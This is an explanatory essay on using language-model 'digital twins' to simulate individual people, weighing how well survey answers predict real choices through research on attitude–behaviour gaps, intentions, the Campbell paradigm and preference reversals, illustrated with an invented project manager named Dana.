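# Simulating what people say and simulating what they value: survey attitudes, lived values and real choices

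## What a simulated person is and what it can be judged on

A person simulation is a computer model meant to respond as one particular real person would. Social scientists have used simulated people for years, mostly as simple agents that followed rules a researcher had written by hand. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, a researcher can instead describe a person in ordinary prose and ask the model how that person would reply. The simplest descriptions list only demographics (age, race, party), and the result resembles a type more than an individual. To make a digital twin, a researcher gives the model detailed data about one individual, usually survey answers or an interview, and has it answer new questions as that individual would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a study of twins built from socio-economic survey data, calls every such twin a "lossy representation"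 because no set of inputs captures a whole person.

How much the loss matters depends on what the twin is used for. A twin may reproduce most of a person's survey answers and still predict poorly what that person does when two things they care about conflict.

### How a digital twin is made

In the best-documented example, from Stanford University, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built twins of 1,052 American adults. Their study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, first used an OpenAI model, and its current version uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

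Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI voice interviewer. The script came from the American Voices Project, an existing interview study of life in the United States, and opened by asking for the participant's life story. Besides the 99 scripted questions, the interviewer made up about 82 follow-up questions per person as it went. For example, it might ask someone who mentioned enjoying nature as a child about their favourite trails. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average. They then filled in the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' views and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five short experiments.

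The researchers then write a prompt, the text a language model receives before it replies. They include the interview transcript, the survey answers or both, along with the instruction "Answer each survey question exactly as this person would". The model itself stays the same, so only the text about the person distinguishes one twin from another. The same model can simulate a retired teacher with one prompt and a student with the next.

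The wording of the instruction varies between groups. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt for digital twins of consumers that instructs the model to use a person's data "as behavioral evidence, not as a script to copy". The data are answers to open and closed questions, so they include what participants did only to the extent that participants reported it.

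The third step is to ask new questions whose answers are not already in the prompt. Questions kept back for this purpose are called held-out. When Park and colleagues gave a twin its person's survey answers, they first removed the questions they were about to ask, and for personality they removed every item on the trait being tested. They also dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview script.

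Some answers are still in the transcript because the participant gave them in reply to a different question. The model can infer others. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work, even without saying so. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten scored survey questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For the rest, the model presumably relies on what similar people tend to say.

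Last, the researcher compares the twin's replies with the person's own. For survey questions, the score is the share of questions on which both picked the same option. People do not always give the same answer twice, so Park and colleagues had all participants answer again two weeks later to measure their consistency, called test–retest agreement. The twins with the fullest data came fairly close to it, matching 72.8% of participants' survey answers, while participants matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

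A second way to build a simulation is to change the model itself. Developers can fine-tune it by continuing its training on a large collection of human responses. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) did this with 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. Fine-tuning teaches a model how people in general respond, and a developer can then add one person's data. With either method, somebody then compares the output with a record of what real people answered or did, and the result depends on what that record contains.

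### Dana's two fives

An invented person, Dana, will help to distinguish the terms. She is a project manager with two school-age children. In a survey she rates both "time with family" and "success at work" 5 out of 5 for importance. A month later her firm offers her a promotion with more money and a team of her own, but the job would require her to travel three or four nights a week.

Dana's two ratings are stated values, meaning what a person says is important to them when asked. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of some object, and researchers usually measure it with a survey answer too. If Dana agrees that her employer treats parents fairly, she has expressed an attitude towards her employer. Behaviour is what she does and doesn't do, including leaving evening calls unanswered.

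If she takes the promotion, an observer may infer that she prefers the new job with its travel to the old job without it. Economists call a preference inferred from an actual choice a revealed preference. Her lived values are whatever actually guides her choices, priorities and reactions over time. Accounts differ on how to define lived values and on whether a person's considered judgement should count for more than her habits.

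Suppose a company builds a twin of Dana from an interview and tests it on her two ratings, which the twin has not seen. The twin answers 5 and 5, which matches both ratings exactly, but the company still can't tell from this whether Dana will take the job.

The scale is part of the problem, because Dana's two fives don't show whether family or work matters more to her. A finer scale might rank them, with family at 5 and work at 4, but it still would not show how many evenings at home she would give up for how much money, standing and interesting work. She has to decide that when she is offered the promotion. Two people with identical ratings can make this trade at very different rates, so a twin that matches both people's ratings may be wrong about either of them. Dana may not know her own rate before the offer arrives.

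If she accepts the offer, she will have to give something up, which could be the school run, her sleep, her friends or the quality of her work. The order in which she lets these slip would show a good deal about her priorities that no answer on the questionnaire captures. She may also regret her choice. She might expect to mind missing birthdays, then find after six months that she can easily arrange her flights around them but minds missing ordinary Tuesdays. Or she might turn the offer down and resent having done so.

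Other evidence counts besides the choice, because a choice can reflect a person's circumstances at least as much as her values. Dana might accept because of the mortgage, or because her manager has hinted that nobody gets a second offer. Her choice predicts what she will do under similar conditions better than a rating does, but taken alone it is weak evidence of what she would want if those conditions eased.

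The twin also has more than the ratings to go on. Two hours of talk may include the story of how Dana left an earlier job when her father fell ill, and a good model could learn something from that. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Joon Sung Park, the Stanford study's first author, gave this as a reason for collecting life stories, saying that the difficult decisions in a person's past help to connect attitudes with behaviour. The idea is plausible, but the Stanford results so far give it limited support. Interviews and surveys made the twins better at predicting survey answers and personality scores, but not at predicting what participants did with real money in the economic games. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out people's self-understanding and expressed values without capturing how these affect behaviour when incentives are involved.

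The attitude–behaviour gap is the difference between what people do and what their stated attitudes suggest they would do. Park calls it the "say-do gap", as market researchers do.

### What people use simulations for

How much the gap matters depends on the job. Four uses come up again and again, and they make quite different demands.

The first is forecasting a poll. The goal is to predict people's answers, so a twin that reproduces those answers does what its users need. It doesn't have to be right about every individual, as long as the errors cancel out and the totals and the spread of opinion are accurate. But in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Smith (2026) found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

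According to Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, the polling company Gallup has built agents from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of its panel. It is testing how fast the agents' accuracy declines as questions move away from the interview topics and as time passes, and will not use them for its published population estimates. There is also a dispute about what an estimate from simulated people would represent. The computer scientist Ben Recht argues that a poll can measure something that exists now or forecast something later, such as a count of ballots. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, Recht (2026) sees nothing wrong with using a model to forecast, but argues that a forecast's success does not make it a measurement of what the public thinks.

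Forecasting what people will buy, or whether they will take their medicine, is a different task because it means predicting behavior, which may contradict what the same people sincerely said in a survey. The simulation has to correctly predict what people do when the product costs money or the pharmacy queue is long, and it should be checked against sales or refill records.

Businesses already rely on simulations for this. The leading vendor is Simile, which Park founded with two co-authors of the Stanford study. In July 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026). In *Announcing our $100M Series A*, its notice of an earlier funding round, Simile writes that people "make tradeoffs they'll never confess in surveys" and that it aims to simulate what they will actually do, and why.

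PYMNTS's *Simile Raises $200 Million for AI Digital Twin Service* reports that millions of patients never fill their prescriptions or stop halfway, and that CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance group, turned to Simile in the autumn of 2025 to find out what would change that. CVS Health's own account, *The Flight Simulator for Management*, describes a problem much like Dana's two fives. Plain importance ratings would have shown little difference between factors, so the researchers made the simulated patients trade one factor off against another. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly mattered most to them, ahead of convenience.

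That is a better question than a rating, but the reply is still a simulated statement. The results CVS reports for its tests of reminders and benefit designs are about the *intention* to refill a prescription. Pharmacy records would show whether patients then collected it. CVS Health (2026) states that the simulations help to decide what to test in the market and do not replace research with real people.

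For this project, CVS cites 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants across more than 200 behavioural scenarios. These totals match the public collection of 210 academic experiments described above, which two of Simile's founders helped to assemble. Most of the 400,000 are therefore probably participants in published experiments, not CVS patients, although CVS says its twins represent real customers and are further calibrated with its own data.

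A third use is acting on someone's behalf. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) separates AI agents that carry out tasks for people, such as booking flights, from agents that simulate people. An assistant does both when it has to decide what its user would want. Suppose Dana took the promotion, and an assistant answers her mail while she is on a flight. A client proposes dinner on the one evening that week when she is at home. If the assistant wrongly predicts that she would accept, she loses that evening, whereas the same error in a poll would have little effect on the average.

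Accurately predicting what a person would do may not be enough either. If Dana tends to say yes to clients and regret it afterwards, an assistant that predicts her perfectly will say yes too. Its designer has to decide whether it should reproduce her habit or protect her from it, and can't make that decision by measuring how often its answers match hers.

The fourth and most ambitious use is to work out what a person would value after more experience. Before she signs, Dana might want to know how she will see the job after a year in it. No answer she gives today can be used to check the simulation. She could give one in a year, but only about the path she took, and the year will have changed her. By then she may have learned something about what matters to her, or she may only have got used to staying in hotels. The simulation has to get the direction of change right, and its makers need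 some account of which changes count as an improvement in judgement.

Evidence for one of these uses is easily taken as support for another. Stanford HAI reports that the first version of the twins reproduced people's General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Park cited the same 85% as accuracy in predicting people's "behaviors". Some questions in that survey do ask about behaviour, but the answers are still self-reports. The difference matters little to a pollster, but it matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a patient will collect the next prescription, or what Dana will do about the promotion. That person needs to know what a good score on survey answers shows about the values that govern someone's choices, priorities and reactions over time, and what else a simulation would have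 to get right before anyone could rely on it to predict them.

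## How far people's words predict their deeds

If a twin gave exactly the answers its person would give, those answers would predict the person's behaviour only as well as the person's own answers do. Anyone forecasting behaviour from simulated answers therefore needs to know how well real answers predict it. Psychologists have studied this for about ninety years, and their results range from almost no relation to a fairly strong one. Much of the difference comes from what they asked and which act they compared the answers with.

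### LaPiere's tour

In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States by car with a young Chinese couple. Hostility to Chinese people was common, and LaPiere kept notes, without telling his companions, on how hotels and restaurants treated them. Only one of the 251 establishments they visited refused to serve them. About six months later LaPiere wrote to the establishments to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no. *From Attitudes to Behaviour* (Armitage and Christian, 2003) reports that he concluded that attitudes and behaviour differ greatly and that researchers cannot always trust questionnaires.

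The design has serious flaws. LaPiere didn't know who had answered his letters, so an owner may have replied where a desk clerk or a waitress had served the couple. Nearly half of the establishments never replied at all. The question also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the staff had met two particular people, neatly dressed and smiling, in the company of a white American. LaPiere himself attributed their good reception to such details. And since almost everybody served the couple, the study can't show whether the more prejudiced establishments behaved any worse.

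Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, add that later writers commonly misread LaPiere. He saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, so he thought the questionnaire had failed to measure it. He warned against assuming that an answer on paper leads to the matching act in a specific situation, and his warning applies equally to a twin's answer.

### Average correlations

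Later researchers measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people and calculated the correlation between them. A correlation is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they rise together along a straight line. In 1937 the psychologist Corey, using a highly reliable attitude scale, found a correlation of only .02 between attitudes to cheating and an objective measure of cheating. In 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed 42 studies and found that correlations averaged about .15 and rarely exceeded .30. He thought attitudes were considerably more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to actions than closely related to them.

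*A new perspective on the attitude-behavior relation* (Kruglanski, Baldner and colleagues, 2018) describes some of the evidence Wicker relied on. In one study of factory workers, roughly 80% never went to a union meeting, although 91% of those who stayed away viewed the union favourably. In another, a researcher asked white American women in the 1960s whether they would agree to appear in a widely distributed photograph with a black man, and later asked them to do it. For 59% of them, the later decision did not match the answer, and the discrepancy was largest among the women who had expressed the most willingness.

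Wicker's review pushed psychologists to ask when attitudes predict behaviour. In *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (1995), Kraus pooled 88 studies that measured attitudes before behaviour and found an average correlation of .38. In *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (2005), Wallace, Paulson and colleagues pooled 797 studies and estimated a correlation of .41 for an act of average difficulty under average social pressure. Glasman and Albarracín's *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior* (2006) reported a correlation of .52 across 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 participants.

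Predicting one person's behaviour from these numbers is easier to understand as a bet. Suppose attitude and behaviour both follow a bell curve, and someone bets that each person is on the same side of the midpoint in behaviour as in attitude. Someone who chose the side by tossing a coin would win half the time.

| Review | Evidence | Average correlation | Bets won out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wicker | 42 studies | about .15 | 55 |
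| Kraus | 88 studies | .38 | 62 |
| Wallace and colleagues | 797 studies | .41 | 63 |
| Glasman and Albarracín | 128 conditions, new attitudes only | .52 | 67 |

The 1969 and 2006 reviews differ because they covered different kinds of study, not because people became more consistent. Glasman and Albarracín included only experiments in which participants, mostly students in laboratories, formed an attitude to something new to them. About half of the conditions concerned fairly trivial things such as puzzles. In 44% of cases the researchers measured the behaviour immediately after the attitude, and in the rest they waited between a quarter of an hour and two weeks. So .52 is a poor guide to how well someone's answers will predict a difficult decision a year later. Individual results also vary widely, from −.20 to .73 in the studies Glasman and Albarracín cite.

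The same reviews show what raises the correlation. Kraus found higher correlations for attitudes that people were certain of, held steadily, recalled easily or had formed through direct experience. Glasman and Albarracín found that stability mattered a great deal. Correlations were also higher when the person had something at stake and when the setting stayed the same. The average was .54 when people stated the attitude and performed the act in similarly public or similarly private conditions, and .37 when one was public and the other private. But Wallace and colleagues estimate that the correlation falls from .41 to .30 when social pressure and the difficulty of the act are both one standard deviation above average, which is an ordinary increase.

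Some of the higher correlations reflect how researchers measured behaviour. Kraus found higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own reports of what they had done. Those studies partly compare what people say about their attitudes with what they say about their behaviour, and someone who wants to look consistent can adjust either answer.

Asking people to explain their attitudes may make those attitudes less predictive of how they act, though the evidence is thin and mixed. In one experiment in Glasman and Albarracín's collection, people tried something out and then reported their attitude to it. The attitude correlated .54 with later behaviour among those who simply reported it, but .25 among those who first had to analyse their reasons. A much smaller experiment, with 12 people in each group, gave .54 and .17, while a third found .60 in both groups. The interviews that developers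 use to build twins could have the same effect if the interviewer keeps asking "why?"

### Matching the question to the act

Corey's scale was reliable but did not predict behaviour. Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen thought researchers often compared the wrong things, such as a person's general attitude to religion and whether they went to church on a given Sunday. Under their principle of correspondence, also called compatibility, measures of attitude and behaviour should refer to the same action, target, context and time. In their 1977 review, *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, they found strong relations between the two only where at least the target and the action matched closely.

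The standard illustration that specific questions predict behaviour better than general ones is a 1979 study of contraception by Davidson and Jaccard. Women's general attitude to contraception correlated only .08 with whether they used the pill, while a more specific measure of attitude correlated .57. The women and the behaviour were the same in both cases, so the whole improvement came from the question. Kraus found the same pattern in eight studies that varied the specificity of the question. These are better evidence than a comparison between separate studies, which also differ in their people and topics.

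By this standard, Dana's rating of family time is a bad predictor of almost any single thing she might do, because it names only a loose target and leaves out the action, the context and the time. A better question would be how she feels about leaving the office by six on Tuesdays and Thursdays next month. But the more exactly a question matches an act, the closer it comes to asking Dana to forecast that act, and the less her answer helps predict anything else she does. Nobody can ask her in advance about every choice a twin may have to predict.

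A researcher can also correct the mismatch by measuring more behaviour. General attitudes predict single acts badly, but they are better at predicting a person's behaviour over many situations. Dana's rating may predict how she spends her evenings over a year better than what she does on one Tuesday. A developer whose twin has learned mainly broad opinions should therefore expect it to predict a total of many acts better than any single act.

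### From attitude to intention to act

Even a well-matched attitude is only one influence on what people do, such as whether a patient refills a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, which Armitage and Christian call arguably the dominant model in the field, adds two more influences and proposes that all three shape an intention, which in turn influences the act.

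The patient's attitude to refilling depends on the outcomes they expect. For each outcome that comes to mind, the theory multiplies how likely the patient thinks it is by how good or bad they think it would be, then adds up the products. If the patient gives avoiding a stroke a 0.6 chance and a value of +3, and feeling dizzy a 0.8 chance and a value of −2, the sum is 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2, a barely favourable attitude. The second influence is the subjective norm, the pressure the patient feels from people whose wishes matter to them, such as a spouse or a doctor. The third is perceived behavioural control, or how easy the patient believes the refill will be. These three shape the intention to refill. Control can also affect the act directly, because a patient who can't get to the pharmacy won't collect the tablets however firmly they intend to.

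Armitage and Christian report a meta-analysis of 185 studies in which the theory of planned behaviour accounted for 39% of the variance in intentions and 27% of the variance in later behaviour (a correlation of about .52). That is a good result for psychology, but it still leaves nearly three quarters of the variance in behaviour unexplained.

These are correlations, so they can't show that the intention produces the act. Someone who already exercises will both intend to exercise and do it. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared the groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. Intentions do seem to influence behaviour,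 but the change in behaviour is only about half the size of the change in intentions.

Most of the gap between intention and action comes from people who intend to act but don't. Prestwich and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting and Changing Health Behaviour*, describe sorting people into four groups by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. In the typical study, 47% of those who intended to act did not, while only 7% of those who did not intend to act acted anyway. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* reports a gap of 48% for exercise at the level public health guidelines recommend, again because people who meant to exercise did not.

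Forecasts based on intentions therefore tend to overestimate how many people will act. If 60 of 100 patients intend to refill their prescription, then at the typical rates about 32 of them will do it, along with about 3 of the other 40, for a total of 35 refills. Twins that reproduced every patient's intention perfectly would forecast 60. CVS's results on intentions to refill are open to the same error.

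Kruglanski and colleagues describe several steps between liking something and acting on it. A person who likes something must also want it more than their present situation and believe they can get it. That goal must then outweigh their other goals at that moment, and they must see the particular act as the way to reach it. In the union study, only 37% of the workers who stayed away from meetings thought that conditions had improved since the union arrived, compared with 69% of those who attended. Those who stayed away may have liked the union but seen no use in its meetings. The account is plausible, but it has so many steps that it can explain almost any gap between attitude and action after the fact. To predict a gap, a researcher would have to measure the steps before the person acts.

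### Ratings of broad values

Psychologists often measure values with a questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values, which include security, tradition, achievement and benevolence (care for people one is close to). These ratings are very general, so according to the compatibility principle they should be only weakly linked to single acts. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, tested them more fairly by comparing each value with a set of everyday behaviours that express it.

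Even then, the results varied by value. Ratings of stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the matching behaviours. The relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms account for much of the difference. When everyone is under pressure to do something, such as help a friend, even people who care little about the value do it, so the rating predicts the behaviour less well.

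Dana's two fives fall under benevolence and achievement, both in the group of values most weakly related to behavior. Unless she is unusual, those ratings would give a twin little information about how she spends her week.

### Prices and hypothetical choices

Economists call what people say they would choose in an imagined situation a stated preference. They call the difference between what people say they will choose and what they actually choose hypothetical bias. According to Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, most economists for a long time saw this bias as a reason to ignore stated preferences altogether, except when they had to value things that nobody buys, such as the survival of a natural site.

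People usually overstate how much they would pay for something. In a 2005 meta-analysis of 28 studies, Murphy and colleagues compared the amounts people said they would pay with the amounts they actually paid. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but some ratios were far higher, which pulled the average well above the median. A company that divided every stated price by 1.35 would therefore be about right in a typical case but badly wrong for some products.

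The bias also affects choices that don't involve a price. Méango and colleagues used an American study of ageing in which people under 65 said in 2016 how likely they were to be working two years later if their health was good, and if it was poor. In 2018 the study recorded their actual health and whether they worked. Their 2016 answers implied that poor health would raise the probability of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates based on what people did were smaller, and the estimated effect was larger for people in their fifties than for those closer to retirement.

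Méango and colleagues still use the stated answers to sort people into types. For example, one job-seeker might report a 90% chance of taking a job whatever it offers, while another reports 90% if the pay is high and 10% if it is low. Both may be overestimating their willingness to work, but they clearly differ in how much pay matters to them. The researchers use real choices to estimate how likely people actually are to choose an option. Their method assumes that the same traits drive both the answers and the choices.

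This is a promising model for a twin. Someone could ask Dana how likely she would be to accept the promotion if it required one, two or four nights of travel a week. Her percentages may all be too high, but the point at which they drop could still show something about her that her two fives don't. This approach won't help if the form of the question changes which option she prefers, which also happens.

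### The Campbell paradigm

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, proposed in 1963 that a person who says yes and then does nothing may not be inconsistent. Some acts are harder than others because they take more money, effort or time, or bring more social disapproval. The stronger a person's attitude, the more difficulty they will accept to act on it. Somebody who cares moderately about the environment will say so in a survey and perhaps recycle cardboard, but will not give up the car. Their attitude stays the same, but it is only strong enough for the first two acts.

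Florian Kaiser, Katarzyna Byrka and Terry Hartig revived the idea in 2010 and named it the Campbell paradigm. Armitage and Christian's review had treated attitude as one of several influences on behaviour. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, explain behaviour with just two quantities, the attitude and the cost. Campbell himself had used a strict model in which anyone who performs a hard act must also perform every easier one. Real people don't behave so neatly, and Kaiser and his co-workers replaced it with the Rasch model, which predicts only the probability of an act:

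ln(p / (1 − p)) = attitude − cost

Here p is the probability that the person performs the act, and ln is the natural logarithm. When attitude and cost are equal, the probability is 50%. As the cost rises above the attitude, the probability falls towards zero.

Three acts can express an attachment to family time: giving it 5 out of 5 in a survey, ignoring work calls every evening for a week, and turning down a promotion that involves travel. Suppose their costs are −3, 0 and 3. Dana's attitude is 1, and two invented colleagues, Tom and Ines, have attitudes of −1 and 3. The model then gives these probabilities:

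| | Rates family 5 out of 5 | Ignores calls for a week | Turns down the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom (attitude −1) | 88% | 27% | 2% |
| Dana (attitude 1) | 98% | 73% | 12% |
| Ines (attitude 3) | over 99% | 95% | 50% |

Dana will almost certainly tick the 5 on the survey and will probably take the job, though nothing about her will have changed in between. Ticking the 5 demands so little that the survey item hardly distinguishes Dana, Tom and Ines. The week of unanswered calls distinguishes them much better. The promotion separates Ines from the other two but hardly distinguishes Dana from Tom.

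LaPiere's results fit this reading. Refusing Chinese guests by post is easier than turning away a polite couple at the desk, which means a scene in front of other customers and the loss of a night's takings. An innkeeper with a moderate prejudice would refuse by post but not in person. A truly inconsistent innkeeper would be one who turned the couple away in person and then wrote that Chinese guests were welcome. The couple were refused only once on the whole tour, so there can have been at most one such innkeeper.

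The oldest objection is that the argument is circular. If a researcher infers Dana's attitude from her acts, explaining the same acts by that attitude adds nothing, as Campbell himself saw. Kaiser and Wilson answer that researchers can measure the attitude with one set of responses and use it to predict a different set. Using data from the 1984 American presidential election, they estimate attitudes from voters' opinions of and feelings about the candidates, then use those attitudes to predict how people voted. This answers the charge of circularity, although the votes were self-reported after the election.

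The assumption that an act is about equally difficult for everyone in a given society is harder to defend. Kaiser and Wilson accept that researchers have to check this in each setting. It may hold for recycling cardboard where every street has the same bins, but ignoring evening calls is harder for an employee on probation than for one with a relaxed manager.

Choices like Dana's raise a deeper problem for a model with a single attitude and a common cost. By refusing the promotion, she would give up work she would have enjoyed and standing she would have gained. How much these losses add to the cost depends on how much she values them, so the cost partly reflects another of her own values. The model suits a goal such as protecting the environment, which a person can pursue to a greater or lesser degree. It is much less suited to conflicts between two things a person cares about, which are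 the choices that show their priorities.

Findings also differ on whether attitudes predict behavior less well when the behavior is difficult. Wallace and colleagues found lower correlations for difficult acts. *The Attitude-Behavior Relationship*, an analysis of five environmental surveys, found an average correlation of .54 and a weaker relation only for extremely easy and extremely difficult acts, probably for methodological reasons. One such reason, which the table illustrates, may be that when nearly everyone or nearly no one performs an act, there is little variation for attitudes to predict. A low correlation for a very difficult act may therefore be weak evidence about how sincere people are.

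Under the paradigm, a single yes or refusal shows only roughly how committed a person is to a goal. *Environmental Attitudes in 28 European Countries Derived From Atheoretically Compiled Opinions* explains that researchers have to look at a whole array of acts to measure that commitment. In practice they mostly ask people to report those acts, so the measure accounts for how difficult each act is but still has the weaknesses of self-report. The formula also can't be used to determine whether the easy acts or the difficult ones should count as a person's real values.

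### Estimating the gap in a new domain

A builder can estimate the attitude–behaviour gap for a particular act by studying real people before simulating anyone. There is no general figure to use instead. The refill example can also illustrate how to make this estimate.

1. Describe the act by its action, target, context and time. "Takes medication responsibly" is too vague. "Collects the blood-pressure tablets from the usual pharmacy within seven days of the due date" is an act that somebody can look up in the pharmacy's records.

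2. Write a question that matches the description, and ask for a percentage chance. A patient who says 60% and one who says 95% would both answer yes to a plain question.

3. Look for published results on the same kind of act, and separate those with recorded behaviour from those with self-reports. They may be scarce. In *Psychological Predictors of Energy Saving Behavior*, a meta-analysis, attitudes correlated .57 with intentions and .31 with self-reported behaviour. For actual behaviour the estimate was .34, but the margin of error ran from −.10 to .67, so it could be anything from no relation to a strong one. Where nothing better exists, the reviews above suggest starting from a correlation of .3 to .5 for a closely matched question and about .15 for a broad rating set against a single act.

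4. Adjust for cost. List what stands between the patient and the act, such as the price, the queue, the side effects or a sceptical spouse, and expect a larger shortfall where the list is long. If some patients have their tablets delivered, treat them as a separate group, because for them the act is cheaper.

5. Run a pilot. Ask a few hundred patients the question, wait until the seven days have passed, and check the records. Include a group that never gets the question, since asking people about their intentions makes them slightly more likely to act.

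6. Sort the patients into the four cells of intended or not and acted or not, and work out how far the total is off and how well the answers pick out individuals.

Suppose 300 patients answer, and 240 of them put their chance of collecting their tablets on time above 50%. Pharmacy records show that 150 of these 240 collected on time, as did 15 of the other 60. The pharmacy would have expected 80% to collect based on the answers, but 55% did, a difference of 25 points. The correlation between intending and collecting is .30. Predicting each patient's behaviour from their answer is right for 195 of the 300, or 65%, compared with 55% for assuming that everybody collects.

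The error in the total is fairly easy to correct. Next time, the pharmacy can count 62.5% of the patients who say yes and 25% of those who say no, with margins of about 6 and 11 points respectively. These rates don't improve the individual predictions, because they don't show which of the 240 will stay at home. For that, the pharmacy needs information that the patients' answers didn't contain, such as whether they collected last time. It will also have to repeat the pilot if the price changes or the branch closes, because the rates reflect the conditions under which these patients chose.

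## When preferences reverse with the way a choice is put

The corrections in the refill example work only if people rank their options the same way no matter how someone asks them, and often they don't. In a preference reversal, the option a person ranks higher changes because of how or when a researcher elicits the preference. Dana might rank the promotion above her present job when she compares the two directly, but below it when she puts a price on each. A researcher would then have to choose one of the two procedures before judging whether her twin has her preference right.

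### A safe bet and a long shot

Psychologists usually demonstrate the effect with a pair of bets. One gives an 8/9 chance of winning $4, the other a 1/9 chance of winning $40, and losing either pays nothing. A bet's expected value is the prize times the chance of winning it, so the safer bet is worth $3.56 and the long shot $4.44. Many people would rather play the safer bet, but the same people ask more for the long shot when naming the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In standard economic theory, both answers come from one underlying scale of value, so they should rank the bets in the same order.

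Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic predicted the effect before they looked for it. They had noticed that people mostly go by the odds when they choose between bets, but by the sums of money when they set a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, had 173 male students choose between imaginary bets of this kind and then, about an hour later, name a selling price for each bet on its own. Over six pairs of bets, their answers combined like this:

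| | Higher price on the safe bet | Higher price on the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, but when they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

Carelessness would not produce such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested a model in which every answer came from one true ranking plus occasional mistakes, with separate error rates for choosing and pricing. No combination of rates fitted the data, and the closest predicted equal numbers of both kinds of reversal. The students' preferences weren't weak either. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safe bet at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it and 3.06 when they didn't.

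In a smaller experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for real money. They made every choice and set every price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student chose a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points all three times, but he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

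A trader could keep taking points from the student for as long as he stuck to these answers. The trader sells him the long shot for 550, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys that back for 400. The student is now 150 points poorer and owns no bet, so the trader can begin again. Economists call this a money pump. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose preferences had reversed and tried to persuade them to change their answers. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing about the money pump. The other two insisted that their original answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

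In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that patrons of a Las Vegas casino also reversed their preferences. For one pair of bets, 87% of the people who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the other.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then tried to explain the effect away. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995), they started from 13 possible objections. They added special incentives, let participants say that they were indifferent, checked for bargaining habits, and had economists run the sessions in case people behaved oddly in front of psychologists. The reversals remained. Other economists raised the payoffs or put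 the cash on a desk in front of the participant, and still found many reversals. One team also made the expected values of the two bets unequal, which matters for simulations because it suggests that reversals are not confined to options that are almost equally good.

### Where the mismatch comes from

A reversal might mean that a person's choices are intransitive, so that they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It might also mean that the prices they put on the options don't match their choices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by adding a third option, a fixed sum of cash between the person's two prices.

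Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. The experimenter then offers them a choice between $3.50 and each bet in turn. If they take the $3.50 over the long shot, they overpriced the long shot. If they choose the safe bet over the $3.50, they underpriced the safe bet. But if they choose the long shot over the $3.50, and the $3.50 over the safe bet, their preferences are circular, because they already chose the safe bet over the long shot.

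Only 10% of the reversals were intransitive. In nearly two thirds, people overpriced the long shot but did not underprice the safe bet. In the remaining quarter or so, they underpriced the safe bet, sometimes while also overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" here only means setting a price too high to fit one's own choices, which doesn't show that the choices are the true preference and the prices a mistake. These proportions may differ in other settings, since later experiments with delayed payments found a good deal of intransitive choice.

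Still, the result is fairly encouraging for simulation because it suggests that people are mostly orderly within one procedure. In 2017 Loomes and Pogrebna allowed for randomness in people's answers and also found regular patterns within choices and within valuations, but the two tasks seemed to draw on different thought processes.

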